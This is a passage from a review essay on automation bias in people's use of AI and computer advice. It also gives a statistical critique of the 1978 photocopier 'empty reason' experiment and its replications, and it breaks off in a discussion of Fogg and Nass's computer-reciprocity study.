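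In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the AI declined 6%. When the advice appeared unasked, people declined 35% without AI and 1% with it. Across the experiments with no money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of questions correctly and people with AI 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale.

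Marcoccia and colleagues argue that, because the advice was usually wrong, people could not have been delegating sensibly to a reliable tool. But whether it's sensible to trust a source depends on what a person knows about it, not on whether it turns out to be right. The participants did not know which model they were using. The researchers also gave the same questions to three leading models, which all failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. Someone who expected an AI to know the colour of a film costume was making a reasonable guess about AI in general, even though the model in the experiment was usually wrong.

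In some conditions, people earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Answering therefore paid, on average, whenever they were more than 50% sure. With AI advice and money at stake, their average confidence was 73.5, so answering was reasonable given what they believed. Their mistake was trusting the AI too much, which led them to decline less often.

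The fall in correct answers is harder to excuse, because some people must have given up answers they would have got right on their own. Even small payments reduced the fall. When the advice appeared automatically, people with money at stake got 14% of the questions right, compared with 7% for people without. Payment made no difference to accuracy among people who had no AI, so it probably helped by making people more willing to override the advice. When people could choose whether to consult the AI, they consulted it less often if money was at stake, which is consistent with the formula for when to check.

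### A machine that is wrong every time

People might stop trusting a bad adviser once they discover its record. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with a language model. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular answer each time, whether or not it was true. On the first four questions, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer.

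In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the model persuaded 95% of them when its first four answers had been right and 61% when all four had been wrong. In the second experiment, 128 students got no such feedback, and the figures were 90% and 89%.

Students had little confidence in their original answers to those fifth questions, so they had little reason to resist the advice. For the third experiment, with 420 students, the researchers chose a fifth question that each student had answered correctly and with great confidence. Some students had a conversation, while others saw only a message giving the supposedly correct answer, with no argument. The table shows how often students switched to the wrong answer.

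| Form of advice | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare message, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Bare message, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Feedback protected students from a model with a bad record, but it made them more vulnerable to one with a good record that then misled them. Overall, conversations changed 42% of answers, and bare messages changed 17%. Few experiments on wrong advice vary whether people get a reason, as this one does. But the conversations also differed from the messages in other ways, since students could ask questions and spent more time on the advice. The model's arguments also had content, even when they were false, so they were not placebic justifications.

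The fourth experiment compared the language model with human advisers, who were other participants. Students followed the model 83% of the time and the humans 65%, and a good record increased compliance more for the model than for the humans. Most research on automation bias doesn't compare a machine with a person. This experiment did, but the model and the humans wrote their own arguments, and the model's may have been better.

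The first conversation in each of the first two experiments was about questions students felt sure about. A model that disagreed with them persuaded them 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On questions they were unsure about, it was equally persuasive with true and false answers. People seem to need some knowledge of their own to recognise bad advice, which may also be why the most experienced radiologists resisted it best.

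### When people reject a machine's advice

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found the opposite of automation bias in people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake. They often used the algorithm less afterward, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person, which is called algorithm appreciation. Shaw and Nave cite both findings and say that people prefer algorithms in structured tasks.

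A third possibility is that people follow machines selectively. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach describe an experiment in which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no general automation bias, but participants were more likely to rely on an algorithm's negative assessment of someone if that person belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this tendency to adopt advice that matches existing beliefs "selective adherence".

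Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's hiring experiment partly supports this. People who saw biased scores changed more of them than people who saw unbiased ones, so on average they relied on the biased algorithm less. But participants with more negative attitudes towards the group it disadvantaged were more likely to miss the bias. Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Warning*, similarly predicted that doctors would challenge a language model less when it told them what they wanted to hear, for example by recommending an oral antibiotic that would let a patient leave hospital too early.

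The findings on algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion conflict less than those names suggest, because the experiments put people in different situations. Dietvorst's participants saw the algorithm fail. Lyell's students had only a general warning that alerts were sometimes wrong, and Marcoccia's participants had no easy way to detect errors. Jones produced both patterns in one series of experiments, in which students trusted the model from the start and lost trust only when feedback exposed its errors. On this account, people often trust an algorithm until they see it fail and become averse to it afterwards.

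Timing can't explain everything, because even after four exposed errors, Jones's model still persuaded 61% of students on a question they were unsure about. With only two options, doing the opposite of what a consistently wrong adviser said would have given them the right answer every time. A person's own opinion also matters, because someone with a firm view can reject advice that contradicts it, while someone who is unsure has little basis for doing so. Rejecting the advice helps when the view is based on knowledge, but does harm when it is based on prejudice. The same would happen with a human adviser, so selective adherence is not evidence of special deference to machines.

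The experiments also measure different behaviour, in some cases choosing in advance whether to use an algorithm and in others accepting an answer already on the screen. A person might prefer a human doctor to a diagnostic program and still fail to correct the program's mistakes.

### Artificial error rates, small stakes and unvaried reasons

Experimenters choose how often the machine is wrong, and they usually choose a high rate to collect enough errors to analyse. Lyell's system was wrong in half of the cases that had alerts, Dratsch's in 12 of the 40 cases after the first ten, and Marcoccia's almost always. The results show how people respond to an error, but not how many mistakes they would make with a real product. If real systems fail less often, people have fewer errors to follow but also fewer chances to learn that they should check.

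The stakes are also low or imaginary. Lyell's students got two cinema vouchers, and no patient could suffer from their prescriptions. The payments in Shaw and Nave's and Marcoccia's experiments were real but amounted to cents. Even these payments changed people's behaviour, so people may well be more careful when a mistake could get them fired or harm someone. But a real prescriber works under pressures that a volunteer does not, and nobody tells the prescriber at the start of a shift to double-check everything.

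These experiments rarely vary the reason the machine gives, which is the most important gap in the evidence on the claim about empty reasons. Lyell's alerts always explained the supposed danger, and Shaw and Nave's assistant gave a rationale for both right and wrong answers, so we don't know how many people would have followed either without the explanation. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* similarly criticizes research on doctors for mostly measuring whether a model's diagnoses are correct and neglecting how its explanations affect the doctor's decision. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), other work on AI advice has found that explanations can make people accept both correct and incorrect recommendations more often, while sources can help them reject incorrect answers.

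A small addition to Jones's third experiment would test the effect of an empty reason. Besides the bare message and the conversation, some students could see a message such as "The correct answer is A, because A is the option that is correct". If more than 17% of them followed it, the share who followed the bare message, the form of a reason would be enough to make a machine's advice more persuasive. Showing other students the same messages as advice from a person would test whether an empty reason increases compliance more when the advice comes from a machine.

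## What systematic reviews found about the effort of checking

The result of any single experiment on wrong advice might be due to an unusual task or unusual participants. In a systematic review, researchers search databases with fixed terms, apply stated criteria to everything they find, and compare the studies that pass. This makes it harder to select only convenient results, and it can reveal patterns that no single experimenter was looking for. But a review also has the weaknesses of the studies it includes. If most of them never measured how people do without a machine, a review of 40 of them will lack that baseline too.

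### How often advice turns right answers into wrong ones

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, online 2011, print 2012) reviewed research from many fields, with a focus on health care. Goddard describes the review at length in her thesis. Her search returned 13,821 papers, of which 74 met the criteria, including about 30 on health care and 26 on aviation. Most of the researchers had not set out to study automation bias and reported it incidentally.

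Four of the health care studies were similar enough for Goddard to combine their results in a meta-analysis. Hillson, Tsai and Southern each had people read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, either unaided or with a computer's wrong interpretation. Sowan asked nurses to find errors in orders for children's drug infusions, some computer-generated and some handwritten. The table gives the share of wrong decisions, calculated from Goddard's counts.

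| Study | Without the computer | With the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Hillson (ECGs) | 70% | 87% |
| Tsai (ECGs) | 43% | 52% |
| Southern (ECGs) | 26% | 40% |
| Sowan (drug orders) | 40% | 53% |
| All four | 42% | 54% |

Overall, people were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision with the computer (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). But the absolute increase was only about 12 percentage points, so people would probably have made most of these errors anyway. The confidence interval is less exact than it looks, because Goddard's method treats every decision as independent, but Tsai's 30 doctors made 360 of the 834 decisions.

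Sowan's study is unusual because it compares a computer's output with a person's. Nurses did worse with the computer-generated orders, even though they preferred them, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. Printed and handwritten orders also differ in ways other than whether a computer or a person produced them.

In four other studies, clinicians answered a question, consulted a computer and then answered again. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases, slightly more often than the doctors in Goddard's own experiment. In a study by Friedman, participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 12% of cases and from a right answer to a wrong one in 6%.

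These percentages make the harm look smaller than it is, because they include cases in which the first answer was already wrong. In a study by Westbrook, clinicians got 29% of answers right before they used the system and 50% afterwards, but they switched from right to wrong in 7% of cases. They gave up about a quarter of the answers they had first got right. But none of the four studies had a control group, and some people change their answers on a second look even without advice. In the study with the highest rate, by McKibbon, doctors chose which electronic sources to consult, so some may have misread a source rather than deferred to a machine's recommendation.

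Goddard also looked for factors that raise or lower the bias. Trust in the machine was possibly the strongest influence, and people who were more confident in their own judgement relied on the machine less. Those with little experience of a task followed wrong advice more often but also gained most from the system overall. One study found that people monitored a system less well when they were familiar with it. Another found that people were more likely to follow wrong advice when the screen displayed it prominently.

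The findings conflict on the effect of difficulty. Some studies linked heavier workloads to more reliance, but Xu found that people performed better on harder trials, perhaps because they inspected the data more closely. The findings also differ on which type of error is more common. Skitka found more commission errors than omission errors, while a 1997 aviation study by Mosier found omission errors in 55% of cases and no commission errors.

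### Why people with only one task still defer

Lyell and Coiera tried to reconcile findings from medicine with those from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. Human factors researchers mostly held that automation bias occurs only when people have several tasks at once, but a doctor who is reading an ECG and doing nothing else will sometimes adopt the computer's wrong interpretation.

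Lyell and Coiera searched nine databases for research from 1983 to 2015 and found 890 papers. They included studies that evaluated people doing a task with automation and reported the resulting errors. Participants also had to be able to check the automation and do the task by hand, because people who can't check a machine can't be said to have neglected checking it. Forty papers qualified, six of them from health care.

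The reviewers then grouped the tasks, recorded the type of task and automation and whether people were multitasking, and rated each task's verification complexity. They found automation bias in single tasks, which typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring and were hard to verify. They concluded that the bias seems to depend on people's mental load, and that multitasking is not the only source of that load.

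The effort of checking could explain the findings from both fields. Comparing a warning with a gauge takes only a moment, so an operator with nothing else to do will usually do it, but may stop when other tasks intervene. Checking a diagnosis can be demanding enough that people skip it even when they have no other work.

### Counting the steps in a check

According to *Bias through Verifiability* (Hondrich and Ruschemeier, 2023), Lyell and Coiera score verification complexity by counting the steps someone needs to check the machine's output. A step can involve acquiring, transforming, interpreting or using information. The table applies this method to an easy example, a computer's warning that an engine is overheating, and a hard one, a computer's report that an ECG shows a heart attack. The counts are illustrative.

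| Type of step | Engine warning | ECG report |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire | Look at the temperature gauge (1) | Look at each of the 12 traces (12) |
| Transform | None (0) | Measure how far part of each trace rises above its baseline (12) |
| Interpret | Decide whether the needle is in the red (1) | Decide whether each rise is abnormal, and whether the abnormal traces come from neighbouring parts of the heart (13) |
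| Use | Accept or reject the warning (1) | Accept or reject the report (1) |
| Total | 3 | 38 |

The totals depend on how finely the rater divides the work. Someone who counts "look at the ECG" as a single step would give the second task a much lower score. The totals also don't account for the checker's expertise. A cardiologist may recognise a heart attack at a glance, while a student has to go through the traces one by one.

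Hondrich and Ruschemeier distinguish a system's verification complexity from the user's tendency to verify and from circumstances such as time pressure. They argue that people can check only as well as the weakest of the three allows, so a simple display won't help a user who has no time to look at it. This is plausible, but their evidence is that changing any one factor affects automation bias. That would also be true if the factors added up, in which case a good display could partly make up for a lack of time.

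Extra steps raise c, the effort of checking in the formula for when checking is worthwhile. A high score on Lyell and Coiera's scale therefore predicts that people will check less, but it doesn't show that they should check more.

### Whether harder checks cause more bias

Lyell and Coiera have good grounds for saying that automation bias can occur without multitasking, since a few sound studies of single tasks are enough to show this. Showing that the effort of checking causes the bias is much harder. Their review included only studies in which automation led to errors, so it can't show how often people avoid such errors on easy and hard tasks. The tasks also differed in more than difficulty. Pilots monitoring a cockpit and doctors making a diagnosis have different training and equipment, and either difference could produce the same pattern.

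Few of the studies reported a significance test against a control condition, which is a particular problem here because people make more mistakes on hard tasks even without a machine. Suppose people working alone are wrong 5% of the time on an easy task and 40% on a hard one, and wrong advice raises those rates to 25% and 55%. The advice adds 20 points to the error rate on the easy task and 15 on the hard one. A researcher who saw only the error rates after wrong advice would think the hard task produced more than twice as much bias.

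Lyell and Coiera also rated the tasks after the experiments were over. A rater who knows which tasks produced bias may look harder for steps in those tasks. In a stronger test, researchers would rate the tasks before the experiment and then randomly assign people to an easy or a hard way of checking the same advice.

The e-prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues came closer to such a test because the researchers set the difficulty themselves. It found no effect of task complexity. But false alerts were no harder to check in the longer cases, since students still had to look up only one medicine. Finding a danger that the system had missed did require looking up more medicines in those cases, so the lack of an effect on omission errors is some evidence against the effort explanation.

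Comparing the false alerts with the ECG studies doesn't support the idea that people follow wrong advice simply because checking takes effort, either. Lyell's students could check an alert by opening a linked page, yet false alerts raised their commission errors by more than 50 percentage points. Wrong ECG interpretations are harder to check but raised errors by only 8 to 17 points. This comparison is rough. The ECG readers made so many mistakes without advice that wrong advice could add fewer, and an alert may be more forceful than a printed interpretation.

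### Newer reviews of AI advice

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments on AI advice published between January 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. Eleven of the experiments were in health care and five in national security. The most common measure of automation bias was how often people agreed with wrong recommendations, which can overstate the bias. Romeo and Conti left out conference papers, in which computer scientists publish much of their research.

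Some of these experiments support the effort explanation. Cecil and colleagues found that complex explanations increased mental load and made it harder for people to process the advice. Zhang and colleagues, who recorded participants' brain activity, found that the workload from difficult decisions contributed to over-reliance. Cao and colleagues found that the AI's suggestions influenced people more when they had less time to decide after seeing them.

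Other results fit less well. Cao's participants resisted the AI more on tasks that required more logical thought, such as spatial reasoning, even when they were short of time. Jacobs and colleagues found that people were most vulnerable to wrong recommendations when the explanations were simplest, although simple explanations should take the least effort to read. This may be because a short explanation gives readers less to help them spot a mistake, so the advice can be hard to check even when the explanation is easy to read.

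Expertise also affects how hard a check is. Bond and colleagues had 30 doctors interpret ECGs, and when the automated diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell to about 42% among doctors training in cardiology and to 27% among the others. Kücking and colleagues found that, among 210 nurses and doctors who assessed wounds, those who made better diagnoses at the start were less likely to agree with false recommendations. Both results are consistent with the effort explanation, because experts need fewer steps to check. But experts are also more likely to know the answer already, in which case they don't need to check. Dikmen and Burns found that giving non-experts relevant knowledge also made them rely less on wrong AI predictions.

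Researchers also need to distinguish the effort a check requires from the effort people put into it. Romeo and Conti report that in *Check the box!*, a 2023 experiment on choosing job applicants with an AI dashboard, people who checked more thoroughly made better decisions. But the experiment's measures of checking, such as time and clicks, don't always agree. In one task, people who knew that the system could make errors spent less time than the control group on the dashboard's second level, including its detailed view (an average of 195 seconds versus 282), but clicked more there (about 55 times versus 40).

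Three of the studies in Romeo and Conti's review, including Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's, found that people favoured advice that matched their beliefs but showed no general automation bias. Lack of effort alone wouldn't produce that pattern. People may examine unwelcome advice more carefully than advice they like, even when both are equally hard to check.

Recent meta-analyses address the question only indirectly, because they pool people's overall performance instead of isolating their response to wrong advice. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) examined "explainable AI" (XAI), systems that give reasons for their output. On average, people did better with such a system than with no support, but explanations added little to the benefit of AI advice alone. Haag also found that studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains,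 so the true benefit may be smaller.

Explanations should help more than this if they make advice easier to check and the effort of checking is the main obstacle. But explanations also take effort to read, and they may help people accept right advice while making wrong advice more persuasive, which would leave the average almost unchanged. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) describes a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 74 studies that compare the performance of people, AI and the two together. It has the same problem, since a good combined score can hide errors that people made because of the AI.

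The effort of checking may matter more with chatbots, since one fluent paragraph can contain a dozen claims that each need a separate check. Fluency could also make people less inclined to check. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had directly tested whether generative models make automation bias more likely.

On this evidence, the effort of checking probably contributes to automation bias, but a high score for verification complexity doesn't reliably predict how much bias a task will produce. Effort also doesn't explain why people would defer to a machine more than to a person, because checking a diagnosis from a computer takes as many steps as checking the same diagnosis from a colleague. In an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, people in a financial game relied more on advice labelled as an AI's than on advice labelled as a human expert's, even when the AI's advice contradicted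 other information they had. But Gaube and colleagues found that doctors tended to follow diagnostic advice from either source, although radiologists rated the AI's advice as lower in quality. If people do defer more to machines, their beliefs about machines are a more likely reason than the effort of checking.

Requests could be different, because the source can change what a check involves. If a colleague says that a payment "needs approval", the listener can ask who requires it and why. A customer who reads the same words on a bank's website may have to search the terms and conditions or call the bank, which takes more steps. If the effort explanation is right, people should accept an empty reason more readily from a computer than from a person, but only when they can't easily question the computer. The difference would be smaller with a chatbot that answers follow-up questions.

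## The photocopier experiment and its replications

The idea that an empty reason can make people more likely to comply comes mainly from one experiment at a photocopier in New York. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) wanted to know whether people who seem to consider a request really think about its content. A person made every request, so the experiment can show at most that empty reasons work when one person asks another.

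### What happened at the copier

The participants were 120 adults who came to use the copier in a library at the City University of New York. An experimenter sat at a table within sight of the machine. When someone had put their papers on the copier and was about to pay, the experimenter walked over and asked to go first, using one of three wordings:

- No reason: "Excuse me, I have 5 pages. May I use the xerox machine?"
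- Empty reason: the same request, followed by "because I have to make copies".
- Real reason: the same request, followed by "because I'm in a rush".

In other cases the experimenter asked to copy 20 pages. A favour counted as small if the participant had more pages than the experimenter and large if the participant had fewer, so five pages was a small favour to ask of someone with 12 pages but a large one to ask of someone with two. After getting an answer, the experimenter went back to the table and counted the copies the participant made.

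The table shows how many people agreed. The numbers of people are worked out from the published percentages.

| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |
| Both | 37.5% (15 of 40) | 50% (20 of 40) | 62.5% (25 of 40) |

The empty reason worked about as well as the real one for a small favour, but no better than giving no reason for a large one. The size of the favour mattered more than the wording, since 83% of people granted a small favour and 30% granted a large one.

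### The script theory

Langer and her colleagues explained the result with the idea of a script, which the psychologist Robert Abelson had defined as a "highly stylized sequence of typical events in a well-understood situation". A diner who sits down, reads the menu and orders is following a script and doesn't need to work out each step. On their theory, people also have a script for favours, in which one person makes a request and gives a reason, and the other complies. The phrase "because I have to make copies" sounds like the reason the script requires, so people comply without noticing that it adds no information.

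Comparing the three wordings tests this. If people pay attention to the content of a request, an empty reason should get no more compliance than no reason, because anyone who asks to use a copier obviously wants to make copies. If people follow the script, an empty reason should get as much compliance as a real one, and both should get more than no reason.

Langer and colleagues expected the script to fail for large favours, because people would have a motive to listen to the reason when saying yes took effort, and would notice if it was empty. A real reason should still help. The researchers also expected people to start thinking when a message had an unfamiliar form.

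The results fit these predictions, but people could have produced the same pattern while paying full attention. In Language Log's *Generalization and truth*, the linguist Mark Liberman suggests that the empty reason was so silly that people may have granted a small favour out of pity, amusement or reluctance to argue. He also notes that the request without a reason was shorter, so the requests differed in length as well as in whether they gave a reason. Langer and colleagues concede that people may have been thinking about something else, rather than not thinking at all.

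If the empty reason worked because people were following a script, a written request on a screen could have the same effect. The effect should be weaker on a screen if people complied because they find it awkward to argue with a stranger, even allowing for Nass and Moon's evidence that people are polite to computers.

### How much the numbers can support

The most famous part of the result, that an empty reason helps with a small favour, depends on 30 people. Nine of 15 agreed without a reason and 14 of 15 agreed with the empty one, a difference of 33 percentage points. The standard error shows roughly how much such a difference would vary by chance if someone repeated the experiment with new people. For two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂, in which proportions p₁ and p₂ agree, it is

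√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here the standard error is √[(0.60 × 0.40)/15 + (0.93 × 0.07)/15] = 0.14, or 14 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 5 to 61 points. The empty reason probably helped, but the experiment can't show whether it helped a little or a lot. If one more person had agreed without a reason, the difference would have been 27 points, which is less than two standard errors.

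When small and large favours are combined, compliance was 12.5 percentage points higher with the empty reason than with no reason. The standard error was 11 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The combined compliance rate for the empty reason was halfway between the rates for no reason and a real one, which doesn't support the popular idea that any reason is as good as a real one.

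The script theory, however, predicts that an empty reason will help more with small favours than with large ones, which the combined figures don't test. The gain was 33 points for small favours and zero for large ones, a difference of 33 points. All four groups contribute to the uncertainty in this difference, which raises the standard error to 19 points and gives a confidence interval from about −3 to 70. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence for the theory's central prediction. It also doesn't show that empty reasons are useless for large favours, because the confidence interval for that gain extends about 24 points on either side of zero.

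Langer and colleagues reported statistically significant results, but their test for small favours compared no reason with both kinds of reason together, so it did not isolate the effect of the empty one. They also reported that the wording had a significant overall effect (p < 0.05), but their statistic, F(2, 108) = 3.02, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.053. The nearly equal rates of agreement for empty and real reasons don't show that content is irrelevant to small favours, because 93% of people agreed when given the empty reason, which left little room for a real one to do better.

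The claim about computers also depends on a difference between two gains, so testing it would need a large sample too. With groups of 15 and the compliance rates from Langer's small favours, the standard error of that difference would be about 20 points. An experimenter would need about 240 people in each of the four groups to reduce it to 5 points, which would put a 10-point difference two standard errors from zero.

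### Problems with the design

One of the two experimenters, a man, knew the hypotheses and could have asked more pleasantly when he expected people to agree, a problem that a larger sample would not have fixed. The other, a woman, did not know the hypotheses, and more people said yes to her. Langer and colleagues found no sign that the wordings worked differently for the two experimenters, so they combined the results. But each experimenter approached, on average, only about ten people for each combination of wording and favour size, too few to detect anything but very large differences.

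The comparison of small and large favours was also not fully randomised. The researchers assigned the wordings at random, but participants brought their own pages. Someone with 40 pages to copy may have been in less of a hurry than someone with two. Liberman points out that the library's users were presumably a mixture of students, faculty and administrative staff, who may have differed in how much they copied and how much time they had. These differences could explain part of the gap between small and large favours.

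The researchers also did not publish a plan for sorting and analysing the answers before collecting them. *Revision of Reply to Aungle et al*, which criticises a different study that Langer co-wrote, argues that when an analysis is not preregistered, its steps usually depend on the data. This can happen without misconduct, but it makes a p-value just under 0.05 less convincing, because other reasonable choices might have put it just over.

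### Letters and memos

Langer and colleagues also tested their theory in writing. They posted a pointless five-question survey to 40 Manhattan doctors and 40 people from the telephone directory. The cover letter either requested or demanded a reply, and was either signed or unsigned. The researchers assumed that signed requests and unsigned demands were the familiar forms. Doctors returned 55% of the surveys that came with a familiar letter and 32% of the others. People from the directory returned 20% and 37%. The researchers had expected the form not to matter to this group, and suggested afterwards that such people were used to different kinds of letter.

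Before the memo study, the researchers collected 83 memos from secretaries' wastepaper baskets to learn what kind was familiar to them. About two-thirds were unsigned requests. The researchers then sent 40 secretaries a memo that asked them only to return it to Room 238, which did not exist. Nine of the ten secretaries who got an unsigned request returned it, compared with 18 of the 30 who got another form. The difference is statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which ignores the possibility of an effect in the opposite direction.

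Neither study varied the reason, so neither provides direct evidence about empty reasons. They are still relevant to computers, whose requests usually come in writing and in a standard form. But a secretary who returned the memo wasn't necessarily being mindless, since putting a sheet in the internal mail takes a few seconds and many office requests have a real purpose that isn't obvious.

### Folkes's studies and the reply

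If people respond only to the form of a reason, its content shouldn't matter. Folkes tested this in four studies, reported in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984). In the first, with 82 people at copying machines, fewer agreed when the experimenter gave what Folkes called a controllable reason ("because I don't want to wait") than when the experimenter gave an uncontrollable one ("because I feel really sick").

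Two more copier studies, with 42 and 96 people, included the requests from the 1978 experiment. People agreed less often to requests with controllable reasons than to the 1978 requests, and neither study reproduced the original result. In the fourth study, Folkes gave 69 undergraduates instructions meant to make them think harder about the requests. She concluded from all four studies that people were thinking about what they heard.

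The failure to reproduce the result is weak evidence on its own, at least in the study of 42 people, which was smaller than the small-favour half of the original experiment. The finding about controllable reasons is harder to reconcile with the script theory. "Because I don't want to wait" has the form of a reason, so when the favour is small, people who are following the script should accept it as readily as any other. A selfish reason may catch people's attention when an empty one does not, which would explain Folkes's result, but only if people take in at least some of the content.

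Langer and her co-authors replied in the same journal that nothing in Folkes's results changed their position that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not". That position is consistent with their 1978 paper, where they had predicted that the empty reason would fail for large favours. But it also makes the theory hard to refute, because people can be called mindless whenever an empty reason works and mindful whenever it doesn't. For a proper test, researchers have to specify beforehand when people will be mindless, or measure their attention separately from their compliance.

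Kaczmarek and Steffens (2017), in *Mindlessly Polite*, measured attention separately but did not vary the reason given for the request. They asked 79 visitors to a German university library to sign a petition for students' right to choose which public transport to take to university, which students already had. Beforehand, everyone took a quiz for money. Some unexpectedly learned that wrong answers paid and right answers didn't, which was meant to turn satisfaction into disappointment or the reverse. In this group, 70% signed the petition and 48% questioned it, compared with 44% and 69% of the others.

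This supports the idea that distracted people comply more. But when the researchers later asked what the petition was for, 75% of the people with the surprising payout and 85% of the others recalled it correctly. Many people had evidently heard the petition's purpose and signed anyway, so compliance with a senseless request is poor evidence that someone wasn't listening.

### Later tests of empty reasons

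In *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018) expressed the results of several follow-ups to the copier experiment as Cohen's d, which measures a difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Experiment | Comparison | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Langer and colleagues | Reasons against no reason, small favour | 0.87 |
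| Langer and colleagues | Reasons against no reason, large favour | 0.13 |
| Folkes | All reasons pooled | −0.03 |
| Key and colleagues | Empty reason against no reason | 0.67 |
| Key and colleagues | Real reason against no reason | 0.69 |
| A looser replication | Reasons against no reason, small request | 0.22 or 0.43, depending on which groups count |
| Another looser replication | Reasons against no reason, request seen as small | 0.15 |
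| Another looser replication | Reasons against no reason, request seen as large | 0.21 |

The 2009 experiment by Key and colleagues is the best support for the original finding. It found that an empty reason increased compliance almost as much as a real one, and Heino and colleagues knew of no other published direct replication. However, Key's team excluded 34 of their 163 participants. Excluding a fifth of the sample can change a result, especially if researchers decide whom to exclude after they know who complied.

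The looser replications found smaller effects, and one of them doesn't support the idea that reasons matter mainly for small favours. Folkes's near-zero figure combines reasons that people found acceptable with others that they didn't, so it shows that giving a reason doesn't always help, but not that it never does.

Heino's team also ran their own trial. They had lent motion sensors to students at Finnish vocational schools and wanted them to wear the devices all day for a week. They randomly assigned 280 students to get either a plain daily text message or one that began with a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious". The median wearing time was 4,808 minutes with reasons and 4,909 without. The results ruled out effects larger than about 0.3 in either direction, so an effect as large as Key's would have shown up.

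The trial is better evidence about the word "because" than about empty reasons, since the messages had some content. Wearing a sensor for a week is a fairly large favour, and for large favours the script theory allows an empty reason to fail but implies that a real one should help. The students had already agreed to take part, though, so they may not have needed persuading, and some may not have read the messages. The exact p-values are unreliable because the researchers registered the trial three months after recruitment began, and because they recruited a second group with the same messages after finding no difference in the first.

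A large preregistered replication with the original wordings would settle much of this, but there doesn't seem to be one. FLoRA Replication Atlas' *Studies published in the 1970s*, a catalogue of attempts to repeat published findings, lists 64 studies, including one of Langer's on gambling and the illusion of control, but not the copier experiment. The catalogue is incomplete, since it should list the experiment because of Key's replication, so a preregistered attempt may exist elsewhere.

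### Retellings that drop the large favour

Many people know the copier experiment from accounts that leave out half of it. Daniel Kahneman wrote in the published version of his Nobel lecture that people rejected requests without an explanation but accepted almost any request with one. As Language Log shows, neither claim is accurate. People granted 37.5% of the requests that came without a reason, and 60% when the favour was small. They granted 50% of the requests with an empty reason, but only 24% when the favour was large. Even the small-favour results don't show that people reject requests without a reason, though one could defend Kahneman for using only those results because he was discussing situations in which people don't monitor their own thinking.

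On Big Brains, a University of Chicago podcast, the marketing professor Jonah Berger said that the word "because" increased compliance by about 50%. That is correct if one pools the results for both reasons, empty and real, and for both small and large favours, since compliance then rises from 37.5% to 56%. For the empty reason alone, the increase is a third. Berger said that people were more likely to agree even when the reason was empty, but did not mention that an empty reason did not work for large favours.

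Researchers make mistakes about the experiment too. Heino and colleagues correctly report that reasons helped only with small favours, but they describe the favours as five and ten pages. The experimenter had five or 20 pages, and the size of the favour also depended on how many pages the participant had.

The omission matters most when people use the experiment to give advice. Colorado Probation's *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, a 2018 summary for probation officers, mentions that the experimenters asked to make five or 20 copies. It concludes that people are more likely to do something when given a reason, even an illogical one, but doesn't say that illogical reasons helped only with small favours. One of its example requests is that a probationer book a first treatment appointment, which may begin months of effort. If the probationer sees that as a large favour, the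 1978 results give no reason to expect an empty justification to help.

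## Experiments in which a computer or robot makes the request

In the copier experiments, a person asked for the favour. In other experiments, a computer, chatbot or robot asked for a favour or gave an order, and people often complied. This doesn't show that people defer to machines, because they might have done the same for a person. Many of these experiments did not include the same request from a person, and in several that did, people complied less with the machine.

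### Returning a favour to a computer

Most people feel that they should help those who have helped them. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, tested whether people apply this rule to computers. Each of their 76 participants first used a computer that appeared to search the web for information they needed. Half got very useful results and half got mediocre ones. Participants could then make as many colour comparisons on a screen as they liked, supposedly to help the computer create a palette that matched human vision. Half did this on the computer they had already used, and the rest moved to an identical one.

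Among people who got useful results, those who stayed at the same computer did an average of 11.0 comparisons, while those who moved to another did 5.9. After mediocre results, people who stayed made more mistakes than people who moved, which Fogg and Nass interpret as retaliation. General reluctance to help an unfamiliar machine would not explain both results, because people who moved should then have done worse in both cases.

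The published statistics are hard to believe, however. Fogg and Nass report a t-value (a difference divided by its standard error) of 14.60 for the number of comparisons. With 19 people in each group and a standard deviation of s within the groups,

t = (11.0 − 5.9) / (s × √(2/19))

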